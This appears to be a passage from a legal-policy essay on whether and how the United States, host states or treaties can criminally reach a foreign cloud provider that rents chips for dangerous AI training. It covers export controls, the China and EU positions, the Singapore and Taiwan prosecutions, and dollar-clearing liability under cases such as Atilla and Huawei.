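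The two versions give different results for Tarn. If its customer is designing weapons for a hostile army, the United States has a good argument under Voetelink's version and a poor one under the older version unless most countries treat such help as a crime. If the customer is a commercial laboratory running a training job that only American law forbids, the older version gives the United States no argument, and even Voetelink would want evidence of the danger. The critics' position would weaken considerably if many countries made dangerous training a crime, as members would be asked to do under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues. Prosecutors could then point to a widely shared prohibition instead of only an American one.

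Courts may never settle whether a state needs a genuine connection to the conduct it regulates. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, finds the expanding direct product rules increasingly in tension with both international and American law, but thinks companies are unlikely to seek relief or to win it. American judges would apply a clear statute even if it conflicted with international law. A foreign cloud firm that needs chips also has little reason to sue the agency that licenses them, so the objection usually comes from governments.

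### China's protest of November 2026

*China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that before November 2026, no American rule stopped a Chinese company from renting Nvidia's top chips by the hour in a Malaysian or Thai data center. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access that also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

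China protested the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of overstretching national security. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead. Its statement, in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), complained of interference in normal trade between Chinese enterprises "and those of other countries".

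That last complaint comes closest to the genuine-connection argument, since a Chinese developer renting from a Malaysian data center may have no dealings with any American. The rest of the protest contains little legal argument. Unlike the Europeans, the two ministries did not go through the grounds of jurisdiction, and they relied heavily on understandings between the two countries' leaders, who were about to meet in Shenzhen. They also failed to distinguish between measures that differ legally. By Dodge's reasoning, a license requirement for chips leaving the United States is an ordinary use of territorial power. Dodge had criticized an earlier Chinese report for using the phrase "long-arm jurisdiction", which in American law describes a court's power over an absent defendant.

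China was also speaking as the customer's home state. The country where the data center stands is the more natural one to complain about sovereignty, because the United States is trying to regulate business there.

### The European Union's own reach

The European Union's sanctions regulations carry a standard clause that applies them within EU territory, aboard ships and aircraft under a member state's jurisdiction, and to EU nationals and companies anywhere. The clause covers foreign companies only for business done "in whole or in part within the Union". It has no provision that applies the sanctions abroad merely because European goods or technology are involved.

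In October 2025 the EU banned the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. A German cloud firm may not rent chips to a developer in Moscow, and a German engineer may not do so even from Dubai. Tarn may rent chips to that developer if no part of the business takes place in the EU. If one of Tarn's managers negotiated the contract in Paris, the ban might apply. It is unclear how much of the business must take place in the EU for the ban to apply, and a broad reading would bring the EU closer to American practice.

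European practice is less consistent elsewhere. Since 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to include contract terms forbidding their foreign buyers to re-export them to Russia. EU companies must also make their best efforts to ensure that the foreign companies they own do not undermine the sanctions. Yet in 1982 the European Communities condemned the use of private contracts for foreign policy and denied that a parent company's nationality gave a state power over its foreign subsidiaries. The EU can answer that its legal duty falls only on the European exporter or parent, and that it does not prosecute the foreign party. That difference matters, especially to the foreign party, but the EU is still using a contract to control what happens to goods in another country.

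Arms sales are another awkward comparison. Voetelink points out that several countries needed Germany's permission in 2023 before they could pass on German-built Leopard tanks to Ukraine. The tanks' origin mattered a great deal, but the buyers were governments, which can accept conditions on behalf of their countries in a way that Tarn cannot.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has also refused to weigh other states' interests. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, foreign producers had fixed prices for sales into Europe. As Ryngaert recounts, the court thought that weighing those interests would call the Community's own jurisdiction into question. But because the producers were selling to European customers, the case shows that Europe will make full use of a territorial connection and does not support jurisdiction without one.

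### China's controls on foreign-made goods

China's position is harder to defend. On 9 October 2025 it issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, which would require foreigners to get Chinese permission for some exports from one foreign country to another. The notice covers certain magnets, coating materials and components made abroad if listed Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1 percent of their value. American rules usually cover foreign-made goods only when American content reaches 10 or 25 percent. A $200 component could fall under the Chinese notice because it contains 20 cents' worth of dysprosium, while the American thresholds would be $20 or $50 of American content.

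The notice also covers some foreign goods because of the rare-earth technology used to make them. Under its AI clause, the ministry would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Exporters would have to pass a declaration down the supply chain warning each new owner that Chinese controls still applied, just as US officials could require for an H100.

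The rules on foreign-made goods have never taken effect. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the notice in early November after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Trade Alert's *Temporary suspension of additional export controls for rare earth-related technologies* (2025) also records the extension. China protested against the reach of American law eight days after this extension, and it has not given up its own similar claim.

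### The American reply

Defenders of wide reach can best use this record to argue from customary law, which comes from what states do and accept. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the Chinese notice as China's version of the American rules on foreign-made goods. If the two largest economies both claim control over such goods because of what went into them, the claim looks less like an American peculiarity. Defenders can also fairly accuse China of hypocrisy, but that proves little, since China's inconsistency does not make the American rules lawful.

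The silence of American allies may be better evidence. The Europeans protested loudly in 1982, but Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest when the United States extended its rules to advanced chips in 2022, although their companies were among those most affected. Dodge treats their silence as a serious complication for his own argument, because customary law depends on how other states react.

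But those governments broadly supported keeping advanced chips from China, so they had little reason to attack the legal theory behind the controls. Their silence about chips bound for the Chinese military would not show that they accept American control over every contract in their own data centers. China's imitation is also poor evidence that China thinks the method lawful. It may have copied the American rules to retaliate or to gain something to trade away. Under its April 2026 decree against foreign overreach, described in Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), Chinese authorities still consider whether a foreign state has an appropriate nexus to the conduct it regulates. President Trump responded to the Chinese controls of October 2025 by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff, which makes it awkward for American officials to cite those controls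 as proof that the method is generally accepted.

If the method becomes accepted, Tarn will have to obey more than one government. Suppose it wants to move some servers to a data center in a neighboring country. It would need an American license for the chips if the EAR required one for that destination or the new operator. If China ended its suspension, Tarn might also need a Chinese license for disk drives or cooling fans containing controlled magnets. Either government could refuse because the move would help the other, and Tarn's own government would have no say in either decision, even though the servers are on its territory.

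## The case for leaving prosecution to the state where the data center stands

Tarn's own country can send police into the data center without another government's permission. Its officers can search the building, question the staff, copy the customer records and, if a court allows it, switch off the chips. Some lawyers and treaty drafters would therefore leave prosecution to that country, under its own law or a treaty that obliges it to act. Other governments would only ask it to act and help it do so.

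Leaving prosecution to the host state avoids most of the disputes in the other two views. Everyone accepts that a state may punish what people do on its soil, so nobody has to decide whether American law still applies to an American-designed chip abroad. Tarn's managers would be subject to laws made by their own legislature. They would also be less likely to face contradictory orders from two governments, like those Dresser France received in 1982.

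The drawback is that the host state must have a law against what Tarn did and be willing to enforce it. A treaty can require the state to pass such a law, but it can't as easily make the state willing to enforce it.

### How a treaty makes the host state act

The usual model is the Terrorist Financing Convention, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1999. According to a U.S. Congress treaty document, it began as a French-led initiative in the Group of Eight, with strong American support. Earlier treaties covered terrorist acts such as bombings but did not expressly address the people who paid for them. Like a compute provider, a financier supplies the means for someone else's act, often from another country.

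The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999), works in five steps:

1. It defines the crime. A person commits it by willfully providing or collecting funds, intending or knowing that they will go toward terrorist acts. Prosecutors need not show that anyone actually used the money.
2. Each member state makes this a crime in its own law, with penalties that reflect its gravity. It also makes companies liable when their managers commit the crime in that role, although this liability may be civil or administrative.
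3. Each member takes jurisdiction over the crime when it happens on its territory or when one of its nationals commits it anywhere. It may add further grounds, for example when the attack is aimed at its citizens.
4. A member that learns that a suspect may be on its territory investigates. If the facts justify it, the member makes sure he stays available for trial or extradition, and if it takes him into custody it notifies the other states with jurisdiction.
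5. The member then extradites him or submits the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever", even if the crime took place elsewhere.

Lawyers call the last step the duty to extradite or prosecute. It is meant to deny suspects refuge in any member state, but it does not guarantee a prosecution. A member that does not extradite has to submit the case to its prosecutors, who decide as they would for any other grave crime and may find the evidence too weak.

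The Convention also preserves any criminal jurisdiction that a member claims under its own law and provides for members with competing claims to coordinate, so it doesn't reserve prosecution for the host state. The United States could join a similar treaty on AI and keep all its existing statutes. Giving the host state the sole right to prosecute, or even the first right, would require an additional provision.

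Suppose a new treaty made it a crime to provide computing power knowing that it was for a training run above 10^24 FLOP. If Tarn's country joined, it would have to extradite Tarn's managers or submit their case to its own prosecutors. The developer's home country, if it was a member, would have to take jurisdiction over its own citizens for their part in the run. If one of Tarn's managers flew to another member state, that state would have to act too. And if the treaty copied the rule on unused money, a court could convict the managers even though the customer abandoned the run on the second day.

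Knowledge would be the hardest element to prove. Tarn knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, so it can work out that the customer could pass the limit, but it may not know whether the customer is training a new model or only running an old one.

The existing Terrorist Financing Convention could not serve as the basis for prosecuting compute providers where their data centers stand. The International Court of Justice has held that it covers the movement of funds and not the supply of weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *Terrorist Financing Convention*. Rented chips would be at least as hard to bring under the Convention as weapons, even though it defines funds broadly, as "assets of every kind".

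The same case, which Ukraine brought against Russia, shows that such a duty may achieve little against an unwilling government. The court found that Russia had failed to investigate suspected financiers, but it rejected most of Ukraine's other claims and ordered no compensation.

### Criminal penalties in the draft AI agreements

No treaty in force gives Tarn's country a comparable duty. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that it creates no obligations directed at general-purpose AI. Some possible host states also have little domestic law on the subject. The same survey found no relevant provisions in South Africa, which withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

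The published drafts go further but contain little criminal law. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed that states prohibit civilian and military AI development above 10^24 FLOP. States would also investigate credible threats, report suspects to the United Nations Security Council and accept responsibility for regulating developers under their jurisdiction. The draft's substantive articles don't require states to criminalize violations or extradite anyone.

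Scher and colleagues are more specific about penalties. Their draft would require a domestic agency in each member state to impose them in proportion to the violation. Their commentary cites the fines and imprisonment in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, so they probably have criminal penalties in mind, although the article itself doesn't mention prison.

The penalties apply to people and organizations "conducting restricted research", so they probably don't cover a firm that only rents out chips. The draft's ban on hosting such research binds the member states themselves, so Tarn's country would have to stop the hosting, but it could do so by administrative order, without punishing the managers.

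If Tarn's country did join, prosecutors might have a simpler charge. The draft requires any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which would include Tarn's, to be in a declared and monitored facility. If a national law made it a crime to hide such a cluster, prosecutors could count the chips instead of having to prove what the customer was doing with them.

The draft also treats unauthorized development beyond its limits as aimed at creating superintelligence, whatever the developer says. This shortcut is useful between governments that distrust each other, but a criminal law that used it to convict an engineer would conflict with the presumption of innocence.

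The draft includes no duty to extradite or prosecute. If a manager fled from one member to another, the second would have to prevent forbidden work on its own territory, but no article would require it to arrest him for what he did in the first. The drafters could fix this fairly easily by borrowing the Convention's provisions.

States that never join are a harder problem. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, explains that members would not have to enforce the ban on non-members, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. An American arrest warrant for Tarn's managers might count as a reasonable measure, but the draft leaves that open.

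In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The ban would apply in the United States, so it would not settle what happens to Tarn. But if Tarn's country passed a similar law, the same conduct would be a crime in both countries, which extradition normally requires.

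### The prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore and Taiwan have already used their own laws against people accused of misconduct in the AI server trade. Singapore's case began in February 2025, when police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people, as Lim (2025) reported in *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*. Prosecutors charged three of them with deceiving companies that sold servers by falsely promising that the servers would go only to authorized recipients, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*.

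In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person in the case, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. By then the police had been investigating 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

In July prosecutors added money-laundering charges and, for the first time, charged companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that three Aperia officers falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. Police also seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Gao's *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case* reports that one of the officers pleaded not guilty and that Aperia denies wrongdoing.

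Most recently, in November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person for allegedly consenting to money laundering by two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) puts the total at five people and six companies.

Taiwan relied on export law. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people with illegally exporting high-end AI servers to mainland China, according to the Associated Press article *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The article does not name the statute. The defendants include an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. The prosecutors say 74 servers reached mainland China and another 56 never left Taiwan. They are seeking the maximum sentence for four defendants.

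| Place | Main offense | Law | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Fraud by false representation | Penal Code, section 424B | 20 years per charge |
| Singapore | Money laundering | Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act, section 54 | 10 years per charge |
| Singapore | Fraudulent trading | Insolvency, Restructuring and Dissolution Act, section 238(4) | 7 years |
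| Taiwan | Illegal export of AI servers | Taiwanese export law | 5 years |

The two cases show that a host state can act without an AI treaty and without applying American law. But much depends on its existing laws. Both cases concern where AI servers ended up, yet the main charge in Singapore carries four times the maximum sentence of the main charge in Taiwan.

Singapore's prosecutors are using local law, and the crime they allege is lying to the companies that supplied the servers. Those companies are the alleged victims, and prosecutors don't need to prove that anyone used the chips for something dangerous. But suppliers have reason to ask about end users largely because American export rules restrict who may receive the chips. If the United States dropped those rules, suppliers would ask fewer questions and buyers would have less reason to lie.

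One defendant in Singapore was charged with falsely telling Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them to other companies, according to the Singapore Police Force. Tarn could tell its supplier the same thing truthfully, since leasing out computing power is its business. A fraud law of this kind can't punish a genuine compute provider for its choice of customer. If the developer lied to Tarn about its project, Tarn would be the victim and the developer the likely defendant.

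Taiwan's charge doesn't depend on a deceived supplier, which makes export law a more direct tool. But the charge also concerns servers that left the country or were about to. Tarn's chips stay in its data center while the customer uses them from abroad. An export law modeled on the Taiwanese case would not help prosecutors in Tarn's country unless that country also regulates remote use.

### When the host state profits

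The obvious objection is that a government may not want to punish a business it worked hard to attract. At $2 per chip-hour, Tarn's 2,000 chips would earn about $35 million a year if they were always rented. Most governments could afford to lose that, but a data center with 100,000 chips would earn about $1.75 billion on the same terms. The host state therefore has more reason to be lenient with larger data centers, where customers could also train more dangerous models.

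A host government may also be involved in the business itself. Gao reports that American authorities suspect a company behind Thailand's national AI efforts of helping to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China. The suspicion may prove wrong, but a Thai prosecutor would need unusual independence to investigate a company that matters to the country's AI plans.

Singapore could charge a few local buyers without closing a large domestic industry, even though Nvidia's revenue booked there rose from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years. Lim adds that, by Nvidia's own account, only about 2 percent of its revenue in the later year came from shipments to customers based in Singapore. Most of the revenue booked there was for goods invoiced in Singapore but shipped elsewhere.

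Singapore also had a reputation to protect. American officials were already examining its part in the chip trade, and its police spoke of safeguarding its standing as a "trusted global financial and business hub". Singaporean officials say they don't condone firms using the city to get around other countries' export controls. It is hard to tell how much of the prosecution reflects that policy and how much reflects worry about Washington. To the extent that worry drove the prosecution, host-state prosecution worked because a more powerful state was watching, which makes it a weaker alternative to the reach of American law than it first appears.

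A treaty could limit a reluctant government's choices, but the countries that profit most from lax rules have the most reason not to sign. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to give them a commercial reason to join. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members but allow monitored sales to each other. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, a country that wanted to keep its data centers competitive would have to join and accept inspection. This could work well if the countries that make the chips are members, but poorly if a major producer stays outside and is willing to sell.

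Alternatively, the host state could have the first chance to prosecute, and another state could step in if the host was unwilling or unable to. The International Criminal Court works in roughly this way. The United States would have to wait a fixed period for Tarn's country to investigate before bringing its own case. If Tarn's country had accepted this arrangement by treaty, it would have little ground to object to an American prosecution after that period. If it had not, its failure to act would not by itself give the United States jurisdiction, and American prosecutors would still have to find a connection to the United States, such as the payment or the chips.

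## Whether a dollar payment brings a foreign cloud contract under American criminal law

If Tarn's country does not act against the contract, American prosecutors need a link to the United States, and a dollar payment may provide one. Even if Tarn and its customer never deal with an American, the payment probably passes through banks in New York. Prosecutors argue that those banks break American law by handling it, and that the foreigners who arranged it are guilty of causing the violation.

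Accepting dollars is an offense only if a rule against serving the customer is already in force. Otherwise, the American bank handling the payment does nothing wrong. Tarn may accept dollars from a developer that is on no sanctions list and in no embargoed country, however dangerous the training run. For the payment to matter, the United States must first take some other step, such as designating the developer. An Iranian developer need not be designated, because the general embargo on Iran already covers it.

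### How a dollar payment reaches New York

Suppose the developer owes Tarn $2.88 million for thirty days of computing. The developer has an account at a bank in its own country, and Tarn has one at a bank in its country. Each of these banks keeps its own dollars in an account at an American bank, called its correspondent. The payment then usually goes as follows:

1. The developer tells its bank to pay Tarn $2.88 million.
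2. The developer's bank takes the money from the developer's account and sends an instruction to its American correspondent, naming Tarn and Tarn's bank.
3. That correspondent deducts $2.88 million from the account of the developer's bank and pays the American correspondent of Tarn's bank.
4. The correspondent of Tarn's bank adds the sum to that bank's account and notifies it.
5. Tarn's bank credits Tarn.

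Steps 3 and 4 take place in the United States. The dollars never leave the country, because these steps change only which foreign bank owns a deposit there. If both foreign banks use the same correspondent, the correspondent moves the sum between their accounts on its own books.

The American banks have probably never heard of Tarn or the developer. Their software checks the names in the payment instruction against the sanctions lists and lets the payment through if none match. A designated developer that paid under its own name would probably have its money frozen. Payments for sanctioned parties that do get through tend to carry a front company's name or a false description, which is why fraud charges often accompany sanctions charges.

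Some dollar payments avoid New York. If Tarn and the developer both hold dollar accounts at the same foreign bank, that bank can move the money on its own books. Hong Kong also has a local system for clearing dollars. But a bank may later make a matching transfer through the United States to balance its accounts. Jaeger (2021) reports that a French bank settled with the US Treasury over payments for sanctioned Syrian banks that had been followed by such transfers.

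### How a money transfer became an export

American regulations forbid supplying services from the United States to Iran, "directly or indirectly". Prosecutors say that an American bank exports a service when it transfers money for an Iranian party. A foreigner who arranged the transfer may then be guilty under IEEPA of causing the violation or conspiring to commit it.

In 2004, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in *United States v. Homa International* that carrying out money transfers from the United States to Iran on behalf of others is a service. It rejected the defendant's argument that if he had exported anything, it was money and not a service. The court also described a service, in passing, as something done for a fee, which gave a later defendant an argument.

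That defendant was Mahmoud Reza Banki, an American citizen born in Tehran, whose family sent him about $3.4 million from Iran. The family used a hawala, a network of brokers who can move value between countries without sending money across the border. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Banki* (2011), a broker in Tehran looked for people abroad who wanted to send similar sums to Iran. Those people deposited money in Banki's American bank account, and the broker arranged equivalent payments to their recipients in Iran. Banki received as many as 56 of these deposits, from people and companies he didn't know. A jury convicted him of sanctions and other offenses, and the judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

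Banki argued on appeal that moving money for others is a service only if someone charges for it. The Second Circuit rejected this argument, reasoning that the embargo was meant to isolate Iran and that a free service helps Iran as much as a paid one. The court observed that the embargo covered beer as well as bombs, and called it "deliberately overinclusive."

Banki still won most of his appeal. According to FindLaw's *US v. Banki* (2012), the trial judge should have told the jury that the rules exempt family remittances and other non-commercial transfers. The appeals court upheld only the two convictions for false statements to the Treasury. It also noted in *United States v. Banki* that no rule stopped an American from sending his own money to someone in Iran for a non-commercial purpose. Neither point would help Tarn, because a correspondent bank always moves money for someone else and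 a cloud bill is commercial.

### The Halkbank scheme

The leading case involving a foreigner is that of Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Turkish citizen and deputy general manager of Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank. Billions of dollars in oil money had built up in accounts that Halkbank held for Iran's central bank and national oil company. The United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from their American accounts if they helped Iran use such money, with exceptions for some trade with the country holding the money and for sales of food and medicine.

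Reza Zarrab, a gold trader with Turkish and Iranian citizenship, used a network of companies he ran to get the money out. Atilla and others helped disguise the transactions as private trade and humanitarian aid. Zarrab's companies then made international payments for Iran, and hundreds of millions of dollars passed through American banks, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Atilla* (2020). Atilla also repeatedly lied to Treasury officials who asked about Halkbank's Iranian business.

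Zarrab pleaded guilty and testified against Atilla. A jury convicted Atilla on five of six counts, including conspiracy to violate IEEPA and bank fraud, and acquitted him of money laundering. He served a 32-month sentence and was deported to Turkey before the court decided his appeal. Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in 2019.

Prosecutors gave the jury two theories for convicting Atilla under IEEPA. One was that he conspired to keep the United States from imposing sanctions on Halkbank. The regulations bar transactions that "evade or avoid" their prohibitions, and the government argued that "avoid" must mean preventing a prohibition from being imposed. The Second Circuit held that such a conspiracy does not violate IEEPA. It read "evade or avoid" as a single phrase, like "null and void", that covers only prohibitions already in force. The Treasury had never barred Halkbank from holding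 American accounts, so there was no prohibition for Atilla to avoid.

The other theory was that Atilla had conspired to export services from the United States to Iran, including the execution of dollar transfers. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction on this ground. The ban on exporting services was already in force, and the bank fraud verdict showed that the jury believed Atilla had agreed to move money out of American banks by deceit. The trial judge had also told the jury that a service can reach Iran indirectly, for example through a payment to a third party on Iran's behalf. It would therefore make little difference that the developer's money goes to Tarn, which is under no sanctions, because the American bank is serving the developer.

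Under these rulings, Tarn's criminal liability would depend largely on how it was paid. Suppose the Treasury is considering punishing foreign firms that serve the developer, and Tarn hides the contract to escape notice. If Tarn takes local currency and no American is involved, hiding the contract is not an IEEPA crime under the *Atilla* ruling. If the developer is already under sanctions and Tarn agrees with it to route dollars through New York, Tarn can be guilty of one.

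Lying to the Treasury can be a separate crime. The Second Circuit also upheld Atilla's conviction for conspiring to defraud the United States, an offense that covers agreements to obstruct a government agency by deceit even if the agency loses no money. Tarn's managers would therefore take a serious risk by agreeing to give the Treasury false answers, even about a contract paid in local currency.

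*Atilla* is strong authority for prosecuting foreigners over dollar payments, but it left some arguments open. Atilla did not dispute on appeal that executing a dollar transfer for Iran exports a service. He invoked the presumption against extraterritoriality only against the theory about future sanctions, a theory the court rejected mainly on the wording of the rules. Three years later, the Supreme Court took a stricter view of what counts as domestic conduct in *Abitron*.

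### What prosecutors must prove about the defendant's knowledge

Foreign defendants often say they didn't know an American bank would be involved, which can be a good defense. Both sides in Atilla's appeal agreed that prosecutors had to prove he knew the scheme would use American banks. Atilla argued that the only evidence of this was Zarrab's testimony that Atilla knew about "international payments", which need not pass through the United States.

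The Second Circuit found enough circumstantial evidence:

- Atilla managed Halkbank's relationships with its American correspondents, so he could be expected to know how dollar payments work.
- An expert testified that Iran's oil company particularly wanted dollars or euros.
- Atilla told Treasury officials that Halkbank refused to make dollar transfers involving Iran, which suggested that he knew such transfers were illegal.
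- He insisted that payments for Iran go through Zarrab's companies instead of directly through Halkbank.
- He lied to the head of the Treasury's sanctions office about who was receiving gold.

Prosecutors would have less evidence against Tarn. Its finance manager is not an international banker, and she may have thought only about whether the money arrived. But staff at a company that regularly invoices foreign customers in dollars have probably seen the names of American banks on its payment records. If she had also asked the developer to pay through a front company, a jury could reasonably infer that she expected someone to check the names on the payment.

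Bank fraud does not require the willfulness that IEEPA does, as the Paul, Weiss law firm memo *Second Circuit Rejects Evasion-of-Secondary-Sanctions Theory* (2020) points out. In the Justice Department's view, it is generally enough that the defendant knowingly induced American banks to carry out transactions they would otherwise have refused. Prosecutors can therefore charge bank fraud when they can prove a lie but can't prove that the defendant understood sanctions law. They must still show that he knew American banks would be affected and that the scheme was aimed at a bank with federally insured deposits. Lying only to a local bank in Tarn's country about a payment that stays there would not be enough.

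### The Huawei case

The prosecution of Huawei tested whether such fraud charges apply to mostly foreign conduct. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei controlled Skycom, a company working in Iran, but told the British bank HSBC that Skycom was just a business partner. They said Huawei then used HSBC to clear more than $100 million in dollar transactions related to its Iranian business.

In July 2025 Judge Ann Donnelly refused to dismiss several of the fraud charges against Huawei as extraterritorial. Huawei had argued that they involved foreign statements, foreign parties and only incidental use of American wires. According to American Banker's *Judge clears way for Huawei bank fraud trial*, she held that the charges adequately alleged a "domestic application of the wire and bank fraud statutes". She pointed to dollar clearing and to harm that Huawei had allegedly planned against American interests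 through its American subsidiaries. TahawulTech quotes her saying that Skycom stood to benefit from the transfers "in a roundabout way".

The ruling was limited because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they describe a crime. Donnelly also said that extraterritoriality is typically a question for trial.

Freifeld (2026) reports in *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* that on 24 November 2026 the jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The convictions include bank fraud, wire fraud and violations of IEEPA, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud*.

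Huawei's main defense on the bank charges was that the banks knew about its business in Iran, according to The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026). If they did, it would be hard to say that Huawei had deceived them, but the jury evidently didn't believe this defense. Sentencing is set for 14 September 2027. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) reports that Huawei's lawyer said the company would appeal, so the Second Circuit may have to consider how far dollar clearing can support American criminal jurisdiction.

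Even then, the case may not settle the matter for a company like Tarn. Huawei had American subsidiaries, and prosecutors alleged that Skycom had employed at least one American citizen in Iran. One bank fraud charge in a U.S. Department of Justice indictment named a bank's American subsidiary as the victim. An appeals court could uphold the convictions because of these connections without deciding whether dollar clearing alone would have been enough.

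### Is clearing only incidental?

Huawei's argument that the American wires were incidental has some force. A company that pays a foreign supplier doesn't usually choose the correspondent banks, and may not know which banks they are. It could pay for the same contract in euros with no practical difference to either side. If a few seconds of automated processing in New York are enough for jurisdiction, American criminal law can reach dollar payments between foreigners almost anywhere.

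The argument is more persuasive against fraud charges than against sanctions charges. When one foreign company is accused of lying to another, the American transfer can look like a side effect. But the sanctions rules forbid American banks to provide services to Iran, and the transfer is itself such a service, even if it is incidental to the cloud contract. The United States also has a clear interest in deciding whom its banks may serve.

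The payment also gives the United States a better answer to critics who say jurisdiction requires a genuine connection to the country. They doubt that American technology inside a foreign-made chip is enough, but the transfer takes place on American territory. Critics can still object that the penalty is out of proportion to the connection. A foreigner could spend years in prison over a contract that is legal where he signed and performed it, because the payment passed through New York for a few seconds.

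The requirement of knowledge deals with the rest of the objection in criminal cases, but the Treasury's civil cases offer much less protection.

### Civil settlements with foreign companies

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) had long used this theory mainly against foreign banks. In July 2017 it applied it to CSE Global, a Singaporean technology company, and its subsidiary CSE TransTel. TransTel had hired suppliers for energy projects in Iran and paid them in dollars from an account in Singapore. The two companies had promised their bank in writing not to route Iranian business through it. OFAC counted 104 transfers worth about $11 million, and the companies paid about $12 million to settle.

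In May 2026, Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, agreed to a much larger settlement. It had bought liquefied petroleum gas from a Dubai trader that said the gas came from Oman and Iraq, but the gas was Iranian. According to OFAC (2026), Adani caused American financial institutions to process 32 dollar payments totaling about $192 million. The settlement was $275 million, or about $1.43 for every dollar processed. At the same rate, Tarn would pay about $4.1 million for its thirty-day invoice.

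OFAC said that Adani had been reckless and had "reason to know" where the gas came from, but did not accuse it of actually knowing. The company had checked its suppliers and ships against the sanctions list and found no matches, and none of the documents explicitly mentioned Iran. But the price was suspiciously low, and Adani had heard several warnings that the trader's gas might be Iranian. According to the papers for the first cargo, the gas had been loaded fully refrigerated at a port in Oman, but that port had no facilities for exporting gas in that form.

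A cloud provider would have no ships to track, but it could miss similar signs. A newly formed company might offer well above the market price for 2,000 chips and pay from the account of an unrelated trading firm. If Tarn only checked the customer's name against a sanctions list, OFAC could say that Tarn should have asked more questions. Like the freight company Toll, Tarn couldn't escape liability just because it received the money instead of sending it.

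Like the earlier settlements, these don't test OFAC's legal theory. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with Adani releases the company "without any finding of fault", and Adani gives up any legal objection to the agreement. Companies may also settle for reasons that have little to do with the law. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026) notes that Adani's settlement was announced on the day the Justice Department moved to drop separate bribery and fraud charges against its founder.

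### If the developer pays Tarn in dollars

The case against Tarn would be strongest if it knew that the developer was under sanctions, agreed to bill a front company and took payment in dollars through New York. Prosecutors could then charge Tarn's managers with conspiring to violate IEEPA, and probably with bank fraud, since the false name would help the payment pass the banks' checks. They could do so even if Tarn's chips contained no American technology.

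If the developer had deceived Tarn about who it was, Tarn's likely risk would be a civil penalty, especially if Tarn had ignored warning signs.

Either way, the payment is a poor basis for stopping the training run. A six-day run would cost the developer only $576,000, and if Tarn bills at the end of the month, the run will end before any money reaches New York. A bank that recognizes the customer's name could freeze the payment, but only Tarn would lose money. That risk gives Tarn another reason to refuse the customer beforehand.

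### If the developer pays in local currency

If the developer pays in Tarn's own currency through local banks, prosecutors would normally have no American transfer to cite. The Adani case supports this. Adani bought 35 cargoes of Iranian gas from the trader, but OFAC counted only the 32 whose payments went through American institutions. Payments for the other three were never completed or were made entirely in the currency of the United Arab Emirates.

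Using local currency does not fully remove the risk, however, because the Iran regulations also bind "United States persons" wherever they are. The definition that the Second Circuit quoted in Banki's case includes permanent residents of the United States and the foreign branches of American companies. If Tarn's local bank is a branch of an American bank, it could break the rules by handling the payment, even though the money never leaves Tarn's country. An engineer at Tarn who holds a US green card could break them by working on an Iranian developer's account.

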